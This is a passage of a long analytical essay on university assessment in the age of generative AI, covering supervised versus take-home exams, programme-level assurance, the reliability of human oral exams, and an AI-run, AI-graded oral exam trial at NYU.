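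LSAC's announcement does not mention AI, so its decision is better evidence about organised cheating in remote exams than about chatbots. LSAC has not published a cheating rate, and the closest figure it has published is for score holds, which delay a result while LSAC looks into it. Remote candidates made up about 40% of test takers but a majority of the holds, so they were at least about one and a half times as likely to have a score held as candidates in a test centre. However, a hold is not a finding of misconduct, and a dropped connection or an odd webcam recording might also prompt one.

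Both changes made exams less convenient for some people. PQ Magazine's readers reported that Northern Ireland had one ACCA centre, Devon and Cornwall had none, and one student faced a 280-mile round trip. LSAC allows domestic candidates to test remotely if they live more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with space. LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) reports that 93% of domestic candidates in November 2025 lived within an hour of a centre and 99.7% within three hours.

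The two bodies also treat disabled candidates differently. ACCA offers its adjustments inside exam centres. LSAC has some candidates test at home, such as those who need a human reader, because two people talking would disturb others in the room. These remote exams are less secure, but they may be the only fair test of what those candidates can do.

### The same students with and without supervision

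The clearest recent comparison comes from Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory, an advanced undergraduate course at Brown University. Its instructor, Roberto Serrano, normally held exams in person. In December 2025 a gunman killed two students on campus, and many students said afterwards that they felt anxious about taking exams in a full room. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* reports that Serrano offered take-home exams to ease this anxiety. The midterm was closed-book but unsupervised.

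Serrano had made the midterm harder than usual. Even so, the average was 96%, compared with 65% to 80% in a normal year, according to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026). A report from Brown's student newspaper, reposted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), adds that 40 of the 86 students scored 100%. Serrano ran the questions through ChatGPT and got nearly identical answers. The Decoder reports that many students used the same convoluted proof as ChatGPT, although a more direct one was available.

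He then moved the final back into a supervised room. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more didn't turn up. The 59 who sat the exam averaged 48.6%, and 19 of them failed. The course's average on the final had never been below 65% before. Only one of the 59 did better than on the midterm, and at most two others came close to their midterm marks, according to AInauten's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*.

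The two averages do not cover quite the same people, but the fall would probably have been larger if no one had left. Fortune (2026) reports that 22 of the 27 students who left had scored 100 on the take-home.

Cheating may not explain all the lost marks. The midterm and the final had different questions, students who expected a take-home final may have studied less for it, and some may have found a crowded exam room distressing so soon after the shooting. The matching proofs are better evidence of AI use than the fall in marks, though they can't show how many students cheated. Even without knowing that number, a university can see that the midterm marks were misleading, because a mark of 96% had almost nothing to do with what these students could do unaided a few weeks later.

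Ansari describes a longer comparison, covering 1,066 students who took the same compulsory undergraduate course in different years between 2021 and 2025. For the first four years the exam was a take-home, and between 2.1% and 5.7% of students failed. In 2025 the university held it in person under supervision, with the same content, grading and examiner, and 18.4% failed. The researchers call this an association, since other things changed at the same time. Few students failed in 2021 either, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so some of the rise must come from losing the notes, time and comfort that a take-home exam allows, and would have happened without AI.

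Supervised marks can also fall because students have learned less. Sylvia Kuo, who teaches economics at Brown, told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that her students' exam scores had dropped over the past year, although the content had stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. She suspects students no longer think for themselves when doing the homework. One teacher's impression is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the trials in which AI did the practice for the learner. If she is right, supervising exams will reveal the problem but won't fix it.

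### The regulator's advice, and the reply that exams test the wrong skills

On 11 November 2026 the Office for Students (OfS), England's higher education regulator, and Advance HE published the study that Fleming and Harrison-Graves introduced. It draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions between June and September. It found that unsupervised work is often vulnerable to AI, and that universities usually can't establish whether a student followed their AI policy.

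The study recommends "accessible and robust" assessment and concludes that secure approaches, designed to prevent AI use, will often be the most effective. It also supports tasks that use AI in realistic ways, if teachers design them carefully enough to remain valid. Fleming and Harrison-Graves name exams, presentations, performances and practical assessments as secure formats. Presentations may not belong on that list, because a student can memorise a talk that a model wrote. Most of the evidence of competence therefore comes from the questions afterwards.

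The study gives a good picture of what universities are worried about, but it did not test whether secure exams produce more accurate marks. Only 91 of the participants were students or student representatives, according to McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*. McVitty, who edits the higher education site Wonkhe, finds the conclusions fairly obvious and the practical examples too few. She argues that most universities already know they have a problem and are trying to solve it with little money and no plan to follow.

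Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reported the advice as a call to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, replied within a week that returning to in-person assessment would be the "worst thing" universities could do and would test students' skills poorly, according to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026). University Affairs' *Reconsidering the value of exams in the age of AI* also questions whether success in a secure exam shows mastery of a subject.

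This objection is strong. The hospital assignment took the statistics student weeks. She had to clean messy data, change her mind about the model and explain the result to doctors, and no two-hour exam can reproduce that. A secure exam can also test very little. If it asks her to write out the formula for a regression coefficient, an invigilator can guarantee that she remembered the formula, but not that she knows what it means.

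However, the objection does not show that unsupervised coursework is better. Coursework covers more of what the university cares about but, unlike a supervised exam, does not establish who did the work. A university that wants to make claims about both the wider range of abilities and who did the work needs exams as well as coursework.

Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, thinks much of the dispute rests on a misreading. He points out that the OfS report uses the word "traditional" only once, when it mentions in passing the University of Melbourne's list of secure formats, which includes many alternatives to the closed-book exam. He is right that a secure assessment need not be traditional. Nursing students can be supervised while they treat a simulated patient in front of an examiner, and statistics students while they work on an unfamiliar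 data set in a locked-down computer room.

A supervised exam can also allow AI. A university could give every student in the room the same approved AI system and record how they use it. The exam would then measure assisted performance, but the university would know what assistance each student had.

Others disagree about whether supervision has to happen in person. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* quotes the politician Vince Cable, who thinks in-person exams should replace remote assessment that isn't fully secure. The e-Assessment Association's *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* argues for investment in secure digital assessment. The association represents the e-assessment industry, which would benefit from that investment. But the two sides have little disagreement about digital assessment on computers in a supervised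 room, which could cover much of what the association wants.

### Two lanes, and assurance across a whole degree

Many universities first tried "traffic light" rules, which label each assignment red for no AI, amber for some AI and green for free use. Based on interviews with leaders at at least 28 universities, Wonkhe (2026) reports a shift from these rules towards a simpler division between open and closed assessments. On unsupervised work, an amber label is as hard to enforce as the ban that a red label imposes.

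The best-known version of the simpler design is the University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach. In the secure lane, students work under supervision and the teacher decides whether they may use AI. In the open lane, they may use AI, and teachers advise them how to use it well. According to Fleming and Harrison-Graves, the University of Bath has a similar model, in which each assessment must either take place in a closed, AI-free environment or assume that students will use AI.

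A drawback of the two-lane design is that a teacher can't require students to write an essay at home without AI, even if she has good reasons to want them to. She can still explain why it would be good for them, and students who believe her may benefit, but she can't assume when interpreting their marks that everyone followed her advice.

Securing part of every module would mean many exams. The alternative is programme-level assurance, in which a university secures enough assessments across a degree to support its claims about its graduates, and leaves the rest open. Guidance from TEQSA, the Australian regulator, allows universities to secure learning across the whole programme, in every unit of study, or with a mix of the two.

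Programme-level assurance needs someone in charge of the whole degree, since individual teachers can't see which outcomes their colleagues have already secured. It also makes each secured result matter more. If the university tests an ability only once, a student who was ill that day may appear to lack it.

Ansari offers a way of making these choices one assessment at a time. His nine questions put the rule about AI seventh, because it should follow from the evidence the university needs. Here they are with answers for one outcome of a statistics degree, that a graduate can interpret a regression:

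1. **What should the student learn?** To explain what a regression does and does not show.
2. **Can AI already do this, and for how long will that be true?** Yes, and there is no reason to expect it to stop.
3. **Must she show it without AI?** Yes. Otherwise she could not tell whether an AI system's analysis made sense.
4. **Is using AI part of the ability the degree certifies?** Not for this outcome, though it is for others.
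5. **What evidence of her own thinking does the examiner need?** Her explanation of results she has not seen before, such as what would change if the analyst had kept the eleven patients who were left out.
6. **What format provides that evidence?** A short written exam with a printed regression table.
7. **What role should AI have?** None.
8. **How will the university assure the learning?** By supervising the exam.
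9. **What are the costs?** Rooms, staff, marking time, adjustments for disabled students and a resit for anyone who falls ill.

The answers change for the hospital report, which is meant to show that the student can deliver a sound analysis with the tools analysts use. The answer to the third question is therefore no, and to the fourth, yes. AI is allowed, and the report goes in the open lane.

Ansari also distinguishes "friction" from assurance. Friction makes AI less useful for a task, for example by requiring local data, very recent material or personal reflection, so unlike supervision it depends on what models can't do. Gonsalves, whom he cites, expects such tasks to resist AI use because AI struggles with complex contexts and personal interpretation. Ansari's view that their resistance is temporary is more convincing. Requiring data from a local hospital might have made a chatbot unhelpful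 in 2023, but now the student only has to upload the file.

Neither Ansari nor anyone he cites has tested whether the nine questions lead to more valid assessment, and he describes the framework as a hypothesis about good design. Its main merit is making people state what a mark is supposed to mean before they argue about AI.

### A statistics degree with four secured points

Suppose the student's degree lasts three years, with eight modules a year and 150 students in each year group. Supervising an exam in all 24 modules would require 3,600 sittings for each year group over the whole degree. The department decides instead to supervise assessment at only four points in the degree, which requires 600.

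| What the university claims about its graduates | What students do | How the university secures it |
|---|---|---|
| They understand probability and regression | Answer questions about unfamiliar results, without AI | Exam hall, end of year 1 |
| They can read code and correct a faulty analysis | Repair an analysis on a computer, without AI | Locked-down computers in a supervised room, end of year 2 |
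| They can use AI well in statistical work | Analyse a new data set with an AI system the university provides | Supervised computer room, year 3 |
| They understand their own final project | Do the project with any tools, then answer questions about it unaided | Oral exam, end of year 3 |

Everything else is open, including the weekly problem sets, the hospital report, a group project for a local charity and the text of the final project. Teachers still mark and comment on this work, and students still have reason to do it because it prepares them for the secured points. The department doesn't claim that its graduates can write a clear report without AI, because it has decided that their employers won't need them to.

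The first secured point comes early because some students will let AI do their problem sets and learn very little, perhaps without realising it. It is much better for them to find out after one year than after three. The department might also run short supervised quizzes during the first year that don't count towards the grade, so that the exam is not the first warning.

Students also have to pass each secured point separately, because averaging would let marks for open work cancel out the evidence from supervised work. If the regression module instead gave 70% of its mark to the hospital report and 30% to the exam, with an overall pass mark of 40%, a student who scored 85% on an AI-written report and zero in the exam would pass with 59.5%. Even with equal weights, she would pass with 42.5%.

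If students must pass everything, though, a weak exam question or a bad morning could now stop someone from graduating. The department therefore needs resits, enough questions in each exam to cover the subject properly, and more than one marker for borderline cases. Four points may turn out to be too few. The department should also test understanding of regression again in the second-year repair task and the oral exam.

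A transcript could list supervised results separately from open work. An employer could then see that a student scored 62% on regression under supervision and 81% on a project where she could use any tools, and decide which matters more for the job. Both scores show only what she could do at the time, but a degree does not expire. Pilots and reactor operators, by contrast, have to keep passing tests throughout their careers.

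Of the four secured points, only the oral exam tests whether the student understands a piece of her open work. She could pass the other three and still hand in a final project she did not understand. The design therefore depends heavily on how much the university can conclude from half an hour of questions.

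## Oral exams conducted by people

In an oral exam, or viva, the examiner decides what to ask next after hearing the student's answer, rather than choosing every question beforehand as in a written exam. Universities are turning to orals partly for this reason and partly because a student facing an examiner in person has little chance to consult a chatbot. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports the same shift in European business schools.

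Most research on how well oral exams work comes from medicine, where professional boards have long used them to decide who may practise as a specialist. This research gives good reason to distrust a grade for a whole subject if it is based on one short conversation. A short oral exam is better suited to the more modest aim of checking that a student understands her own report.

### From the opening question to the mark

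Before the exam, the examiner decides what the result should show and picks parts of the work that a student who understood it could discuss at length. In the hospital report, these might be the decision to leave out eleven patients, the estimated effect of the treatment, and an assumption that could fail. *A short guide to oral assessment* (Joughin, 2010) advises examiners to plan follow-up questions too, and make them gradually harder until they reach the limit of what the student knows.

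The opening question should be easy. Suppose the examiner points to a line of the student's code that deletes the record of every patient without a recovery time, and asks what it does. The student says it removes eleven incomplete records. Her answer is correct, but she could have learned it from a chatbot the night before.

The examiner asks why those patients had no recovery time. "They were still in hospital when the study ended," she says. The examiner asks how leaving them out affects the results. She says the average recovery time will look too short, because these were the slowest patients. The examiner then asks what would follow if most of them had received the old treatment. She says the old treatment would look better than it was, so her report would understate the benefit of the new one.

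Next, the examiner asks her to change the code to find out. She adds a line that counts the eleven patients by treatment and finds that eight of them had the old one. When the examiner asks how she could keep them in the analysis, she says she would need a method that can use the fact that a patient took "at least 40 days" to recover. She can't remember that this is called survival analysis, but a sensible examiner would not mind much about the name.

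Another student might give the same first answer and add that missing data can bias results, which is true of almost any data set. If he can't say which way the bias runs in this one, the examiner has learned something about his understanding that wasn't clear from the report.

A conversation is much harder to memorise than an answer. If the examiner has three plausible follow-ups to each answer, an exam with an opening question and three follow-ups can take 27 different routes. A student could practise many of them with a chatbot, but by the time he could handle all 27 he would probably understand the analysis. A fixed list of questions loses this advantage once the first students tell their friends what is on it.

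Asking students to change their work makes the exam even harder to rehearse. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July workshop where about seventy computing teachers concluded that an oral exam should require students both to explain their submitted work and to extend the code, or at least say how they would meet a new requirement. One teacher found that students who had done their own work answered within thirty seconds and knew where to look in their code, while others spent the full ten minutes on the first question, searching through their own submission. This illustrates how large the difference can be, but it is an anecdote, and nobody independently checked who had written what.

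None of this works if the student has live help, and the International Center for Academic Integrity has warned that wearable AI devices now threaten oral exams too.

Examiners then score the answers against a rubric, a written description of what earns each mark. One course in the workshop used a five-point scale that ran from solving the problem without prompting down to finishing it with a lot of help. In the example of the eleven patients, a rubric could give four points for explaining the bias unprompted, three for explaining it after a neutral follow-up, two for explaining it after a hint, and one for failing to explain it even with a hint. Joughin strongly recommends recording the exam so that a student who appeals has evidence.

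Good answers are easier to interpret than bad ones. Some teachers at the workshop had seen students break down on "what if" questions about work they had done themselves, so a poor performance may reflect nerves or weak communication. A good performance is strong evidence that a student understands the work, but not that they wrote it. One teacher described a student who had clearly let AI write the code but could answer every question about it. The teacher felt the grade should be lower but couldn't say why. The grade shouldn't be lower if the course allowed AI and the oral was meant to test understanding.

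### Defences, live coding and random samples

In a defence, the examiner asks about work the student has already submitted. Chris Schaffer, who teaches biomedical engineering at Cornell, has his 70 students defend their problem sets in 20-minute sessions (Gecker, 2026, *‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’*). He and his teaching assistants grade only the defence, so students gain nothing from handing in perfect work they can't explain, and the staff no longer have to mark the written sets.

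In *The Conversational Exam*, Barba and Stegner (2026) describe a format that does not depend on submitted work. In their engineering computing course at George Washington University, students sat around a table in groups of five or six and shared their laptop screens. Each student drew a question from a paper bag, read it aloud, and wrote code while explaining it to the examiner. Students had two minutes for a basic question and, later, three for a more conceptual one.

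The staff had prepared a sheet for each of 60 questions, with a solution, a hint, a harder follow-up and a simpler version, so that examiners could adapt the follow-ups to each student without having to improvise. In one question, the student has to give a matrix (a grid of numbers) that makes a vector four times as long in one direction and half as long in the other. The examiner asks a student who finishes quickly which matrix would undo the change, and asks a student who is stuck only to create the vector.

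Students could search the internet and ask AI to explain an error message but not to write code, and a staff member watched their screens. The marks therefore reflect a little assistance as well as unaided competence.

Barba and Stegner examined 58 students in ten half-hour sessions over two days and were pleased with the result. The average mark was around 80%, though the rubric's lowest possible mark was 25%. They report no measure of reliability and did not compare the marks with those from another kind of exam. A few students who answered badly complained that drawing questions at random was unfair, which was a reasonable complaint because each student got only two questions.

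Teachers can save time by examining only some students. One teacher at the workshop calls on a different subset each week to answer questions about group work, and nobody knows in advance who will be called. If a teacher picked a fifth of the class at random every week for ten weeks, a student would have an 11% chance of never facing questions, so everyone would have a reason to keep up. *Open Preparation, Human Explanation, and Instructor Synthesis* (Miličić, 2026) proposes something similar for mathematics classes. A randomly chosen member of each group explains a problem and answers unscripted questions. The selection favours students who have presented less often, so that evidence about everyone builds up over the term. Miličić has not yet tested whether this works.

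A one-off sample reveals more about the class than about individuals. Suppose a department examines 60 of its 300 students on their final projects and six can't explain their own work. It can estimate that about 10% of the class couldn't, with a likely range of roughly 5% to 20%. But it can't tell which of the 240 students it didn't examine would have failed. To certify that every graduate understands her own project, the department has to examine every graduate.

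| Format | Questioning per student | Staff time for 300 students | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of submitted work | 20 minutes | 100 hours, with one examiner | Checking that each student understands her own work |
| Conversational exam | About 5 minutes | About 78 hours, with three staff per group | Checking skills that a student can show in a few minutes |
| Vivas for a random fifth | 20 minutes for those picked | 20 hours, with one examiner | Deterring students from submitting work they don't understand |

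### What it costs

Examining 300 students for 20 minutes each takes 100 examiner hours. A second examiner doubles that, and a five-minute gap between students adds another 25 hours per examiner. But a teacher who would have spent 15 minutes marking each written report saves 75 hours by grading only the defence.

The conversational exam saves less staff time than it seems to. Individual 20-minute orals would have taken one examiner about 19 hours for Barba and Stegner's 58 students. Their format took the lead instructor only five hours, but three staff were in the room, so it used 15 staff hours, plus the time spent writing the 60 sheets. Each student also got much less questioning.

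Teachers of large courses have mostly coped by sharing the work or shortening the exam. A software engineering course described at the workshop ran code reviews for 200 students with ten to fifteen teaching assistants. To agree on standards, the assistants sat in on the first round together and practised on earlier projects. According to Gecker, another Cornell engineering course gives each of its 180 students a four-minute mock interview, which takes 12 hours in total. The University of Sydney's *What we learned from 400+ Interactive Oral Assessments in STEM* describes live conversations on a similar scale in science courses. Some universities are trying AI examiners, which cost far less per student.

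Scheduling also causes trouble. Jason Linn, a history lecturer at Cal Poly, writes in Faculty Focus that he held 71 oral exams over twelve days, most of them 20 minutes long and 51 of them on Zoom. Six students did not show up. He changed his questions during that period because students were telling each other what he had asked.

### How reliability grows with the number of questions

Luck affects scores more in a short exam than in a long one. Suppose students' scores on any two comparable questions have a correlation of 0.4. Then a single question has a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of the variation in its scores reflects lasting differences between students. The other 60% comes from things that change from question to question, such as whether the topic suited the student.

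Averaging six questions leaves the lasting differences as they were and divides the rest by six, from 0.6 to 0.1. Reliability is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula. For *k* comparable questions that each have reliability *r*, the reliability *R* of the whole exam is:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Six questions give a reliability of (6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, which medical educators generally treat as the minimum for a high-stakes exam. Two questions would give 0.57 and three would give 0.67. Each question after the sixth adds less, and reaching 0.9 would take 14 questions.

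The formula assumes that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next. Follow-ups about the same topic break this assumption, because a student who happened to revise that topic will do well on all of them. Three follow-ups about the eleven patients therefore add less reliability than three questions about different parts of the analysis. In Penn Almanac's *Making assessment meaningful and fun using oral exams*, an instructor argues that the freedom to respond to each student more than makes up for asking few problems. That freedom does give the examiner a better picture of what the student knows about those problems, but not of how she would have done on others.

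### Why performance varies from case to case

In medicine, the choice of case often matters more than the choice of examiner. Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine of Australia*, analysed 1,184 scores from an exam that doctors must pass to become intensive care specialists. Each candidate sees two real patients, spending ten minutes examining each one and another ten answering questions from a pair of examiners.

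Two examiners who watched the same case gave similar scores (a correlation of 0.91), but the same candidate's scores on the two cases had a correlation of only 0.30. Differences between cases accounted for 63% of the variation in scores, lasting differences between candidates for 25%, and differences in how harsh the examiners were for 3.5%. The two cases together had a reliability of 0.42. Hoffman and colleagues calculate that it would take 11 cases to raise this above 0.8, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer.

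One reason is that clinical reasoning depends heavily on experience with the particular problem. A doctor who has treated dozens of patients with severe infections may do badly with a head injury. Some of the 63% must also come from certain patients being harder than others, though the analysis can't separate this from the effect of experience. A board could reduce the differences in difficulty by choosing cases more carefully.

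A second examiner added very little to reliability. Two examiners watching the same case gave a reliability of 0.27, whereas sending each to a different case would give 0.40 for the same examiner time. However, the pairs discussed their scores before settling on them, so the study probably overstates how well examiners agree. A second examiner still protects a student against one person's prejudice, and helps if she appeals.

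*Oral Exams what works and what does not* (Bax, 2014) cites figures from earlier medical research that put the reliability of an oral exam at 0.50 after one hour of testing, 0.69 after two hours and 0.82 after four. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a half-hour oral would have a reliability of about 0.33, which is worryingly low for a statistics department that plans to end its degree with one.

The department's position is probably better than this, for two reasons. Candidates for specialist exams have usually passed a series of other exams, so they differ less in ability than undergraduates do, which lowers the exam's reliability. The department also wants to know only whether the student understands one project, and six well-chosen questions can cover most of the important decisions in it. Neither reason is an empirical finding, so the department should score each question separately and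 calculate the reliability of its own exam.

### What the reviews conclude

*Oral examination* (2019) quotes Norman, who wrote in 2000 that most American medical boards had dropped oral exams about thirty years earlier because they added little to the evaluation of candidates. Some American boards kept them, as did boards in Britain, Canada and elsewhere. *Early validity and reliability evidence for the American Board of Emergency Medicine* reports that average pass rates barely changed, from 94% to 92%, when that board moved its oral exam online. This suggests that the standard stayed much the same, but it doesn't show that either version passes the right doctors.

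Memon, Joughin and Memon (2010), in *Oral assessment and postgraduate medical examinations*, reviewed the use of orals to certify specialists and raised concerns about validity, reliability and fairness, especially for doctors who had trained abroad. They proposed 15 conditions under which an oral would be valid, reliable and fair, and did not recommend abolishing orals.

There is less evidence from universities. Nallaya, Gentili and colleagues (2024), in *The validity, reliability, academic integrity and integration of oral assessments*, screened 2,657 articles and found only 17 suitable studies. They concluded that validity, reliability and protection against cheating all depend on how well teachers design the exam, prepare students for it and carry it out. That is surely right, so a university can't assume its own oral exams work just because someone else's did.

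The largest recent review, *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026), is also medical. It covered 102 studies and found that structured orals, with set questions and scoring criteria, were more reliable than traditional ones. Structured orals had a median score of 0.75 for internal consistency (how well the parts of an exam agree with each other). The review estimates that reaching 0.8 takes six to ten cases or examiners. About half the studies had small samples, and nearly all were hard to generalise from.

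Correlations between oral exams and other exams ranged from 0.10 to 0.74. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues take this as a sign that oral exams measure different abilities, such as clinical reasoning. That may be true, but an exam that measured no ability well would also correlate weakly with other exams.

### How much depends on the examiner

Torab-Miandoab and colleagues found that two-thirds of the studies named variation between examiners as a problem. They also report that examiner severity accounts for 84% of score variation, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.5% in intensive care. The examiner's effect on scores must vary a great deal from one exam to another.

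Examiners tend to agree about excellent students and disagree about middling ones. In *Assessment consistency in special care dentistry*, 24 examiners rated the same two performances. All but one gave the strong performance the top grade, but they split 13 to 11 over whether the moderate one deserved a 3 or a 2. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, notes that examiners have more trouble telling poor candidates from average ones. The decision to pass or fail someone usually falls in that range. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving borderline candidates additional cases.

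Examiners also give students unequal chances to show what they know. Brownlie, in *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating*, describes research on Norwegian secondary schools in which the same examiners asked some pupils fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50. Some of this variation is unavoidable if follow-ups depend on answers, but agreed prompts and a minimum number of topics would reduce it. Joughin warns against standardizing too much, since an exam with no room for unplanned questions loses much of the point of being oral.

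Evidence on training is mixed. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that agreement between examiners rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after training or standardisation. But in *“On the same page”?*, a study of examiners in general practice, feedback on how harshly examiners marked did not reduce the differences between them. The examiners were poor at judging their own severity, and feedback seemed to make them worse at this. A university would be unwise to rely on training alone, and could also have a colleague mark a sample of the recordings without seeing the original scores.

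### Fluency, anxiety and accommodations

Asking more questions does not remove a bias that affects every answer. If an examiner always gives confident speakers an extra half mark, the scores will be consistent across questions, so the exam may even look more reliable.

There is some evidence that this happens. Bax summarises a study of 40 medical students and six psychiatrists in which marks were related to how confident the students seemed and did not depend mainly on what they said. The study was small, and its result might not hold for an exam with a detailed rubric. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, which covers Germany, Austria and Switzerland, also lists first impressions and the "halo effect", where one good quality affects how a person's other qualities are judged. Linn admits that his students' facial expressions inflated his early grades.

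The problem is especially serious for people who stammer, about 1% of adults. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) points out that a long pause may be a speech block rather than a sign that the student doesn't know the answer. Yet marking schemes often reward "confident delivery" or a "prompt and concise response". Hurst wants universities to remove such phrases unless the course teaches public speaking as a professional skill. This costs nothing and makes the mark more valid for every student, but examiners may still reward fluency without meaning to.

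Hurst thinks extra time does little to help a student in the middle of a speech block, and that excusing her from the exam would deprive her of practice and suggest that less is expected of her. He proposes recorded presentations followed by written questions that she can answer later. But she could then ask a chatbot for the answers. Having her type answers to live follow-up questions in a supervised room would avoid this problem without requiring her to speak them.

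Group exams make accommodations awkward. Barba and Stegner first gave students with extra time another minute or two without telling the rest of the group. One of these students complained that they would rather see the extra time on a timer. For the next exam, the staff had to get each student's consent to use a visibly different timer, which let classmates see who had an accommodation. In a one-to-one exam, no classmates are there to see the timer.

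Second-language speakers may need more time to explain something they understand well. Joughin's criterion is whether the exam demands a higher level of language than the course or the student's future work does. A student training to be a hospital statistician will have to explain results to doctors, so it is fair to expect her to make herself understood, but not to mark her down for her accent or for speaking slowly. Some teachers at the computing workshop suggested letting students take the exam in another language on request, though this requires an examiner who speaks it.

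Evidence is mixed on whether orals make students more anxious than other exams. *Oral examination* found no evidence that they are more stressful, but Brownlie cites a German study in which university students were more anxious in orals than in written exams. Practice sessions, clear criteria and easy opening questions may ease anxiety. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, criticise universities for starting to assess speaking without teaching it, which favours students who already know how academic conversations work. Even with preparation, orals may not suit everyone, and LSE's *Oral assessments* accepts that a small number of students should have an alternative.

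Oral exams can also be fairer than written ones for some students, such as those with dyslexia or impaired vision. The examiner can rephrase a question that a student has misunderstood. Linn's students also liked being able to take the exam from home.

There is very little evidence on how well any of these accommodations work. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report smaller racial gaps in grades after standardisation, and 72% to 96% of students in their studies approved of structured or online orals. Neither finding shows whether a student who stammers gets the mark her knowledge deserves. Researchers could test this by having some examiners mark recordings and others mark transcripts with the pauses and repetitions removed. If using transcripts raised marks more for students who stammer than for other students of similar ability, the examiners who heard the recordings had been marking their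 speech.

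## Oral exams conducted and graded by AI

Oral exams take a lot of examiners' time. An AI system can question hundreds of students at once, ask follow-up questions and grade the transcripts, usually for a few dollars a student or less. Universities have begun to try this, and their trials leave little doubt that it is practical, but it is much less clear whether the grades are valid.

### The New York University exam

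In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe the final exam of a course on managing AI products at New York University's business school. Their students had been handing in thoughtful project reports, but in class many could not explain a single decision from their own work. So 36 students in fall 2025 and 37 in spring 2026 took an oral exam run by AI. They took it at home, at any time within nine days, and recorded themselves on a webcam.

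Three voice agents (AI models that listen and speak) each ran one part of the exam. The first checked the student's identity. The second asked about the student's project, working from a summary of it. The third discussed a real product from the course, such as Netflix's recommendations. Dividing the exam kept a mistake in one part from spreading to the next.

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 then graded the transcript separately. Each scored problem framing, metrics, risk and ethics, experimentation, and communication out of four, and quoted the student to support every score. Next, each model read the other two's scores and reasons, labelled "Peer 1" and "Peer 2", and had to revise or defend its own. In one exam, a model lowered its score for problem framing because a peer had pointed out that the student ignored second-order effects. It did not take points off for metrics, arguing that estimating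 60 instead of 62.5 in mental arithmetic did not show a lack of understanding. Finally, Claude, acting as chair, read everything and wrote a grade out of 20 with feedback.

A person reviews an exam if Claude's and GPT-5's totals differ by more than one point, or if Gemini's is more than two points from their midpoint. This rule flagged one of the 37 spring exams. Ipeirotis and Rizakos designed it after studying how the models' totals differed in these same two groups, so it may flag a larger or smaller share of exams elsewhere.

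| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 22 min | 30 min |
| Krippendorff's alpha before deliberation | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Krippendorff's alpha after deliberation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| All three models gave the same score, before and after | 29%, then 74% | 49%, then 86% |
| Grading cost per exam | $0.29 | $0.96 |
| Agent's questions that were really several questions | 31% | 11% |
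| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Students who would prefer a written exam | 57% | 53% |
| Students who would prefer a human oral exam | 27% | 19% |
| Students who would prefer an AI oral exam | 13% | 25% |

The university has since opened the system to instructors anywhere. According to NYU Stern's *Viva*, more than 1,000 students have taken an exam on it. The current version flags an exam when the models remain more than two points apart on any scored quality or more than three on the total. By default, students don't see a grade until the instructor releases it.

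### What the agreement figures mean

Krippendorff's alpha measures how well graders agree after allowing for the agreement they would reach by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between graders who scored the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between scores picked at random from the whole set. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. In the fall exams, deliberation raised alpha from 0.52 to 0.86, which means disagreement fell from 48% of the chance level to 14%.

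Most of the original disagreement came from Gemini, whose scores averaged 16.3 out of 20, compared with 13.0 for Claude. After deliberation, Gemini's average fell by 1.3 points and Claude's rose by 0.9. Dropping Gemini would have raised alpha for the total score to 0.97. Ipeirotis and Rizakos kept it anyway because a lenient grader forces the strict ones to justify their deductions, which seems sensible.

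These figures measure how consistently the models graded one transcript, not how the same student would have done on a different product. In the intensive care exam, the choice of case mattered far more than the choice of examiner. AI could help with this problem by making repeated exams affordable. The university's $99-a-month voice subscription covered all the speaking time in both terms. Once a subscription's allowance runs out, a 30-minute exam costs about $3.40 including grading. At that rate, six exams for each of 300 students would cost about $6,100, compared with $45,000 for two human graders at $25 an hour each. An instructor would also need four to eight hours to write a new exam and rubric.

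### What went wrong, and the repairs

The agent had instructions never to ask two questions at once, but it often did. In one turn, it asked a student who the product's user was, what decision the user would make differently, which metric mattered most and which other metric might suffer. Over half of the suggestions in the fall survey mentioned this problem. For the spring exams, Ipeirotis and Rizakos added a program that detects when the model has written more than one question and makes it write a single one instead. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They also told the grading models to mark students only on the parts of a question they had answered.

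Their instructions for choosing a product as the exam topic failed too. They told the agent to pick one of eight at random, but it picked Zillow's home-buying programme in six of the first seven exams. After they removed Zillow from the list, it picked predictive policing in 14 of the next 22, which made the topic easy to guess. In spring, ordinary code drew the topic at random instead. All eight products came up over 37 exams, and none came up more than eight times.

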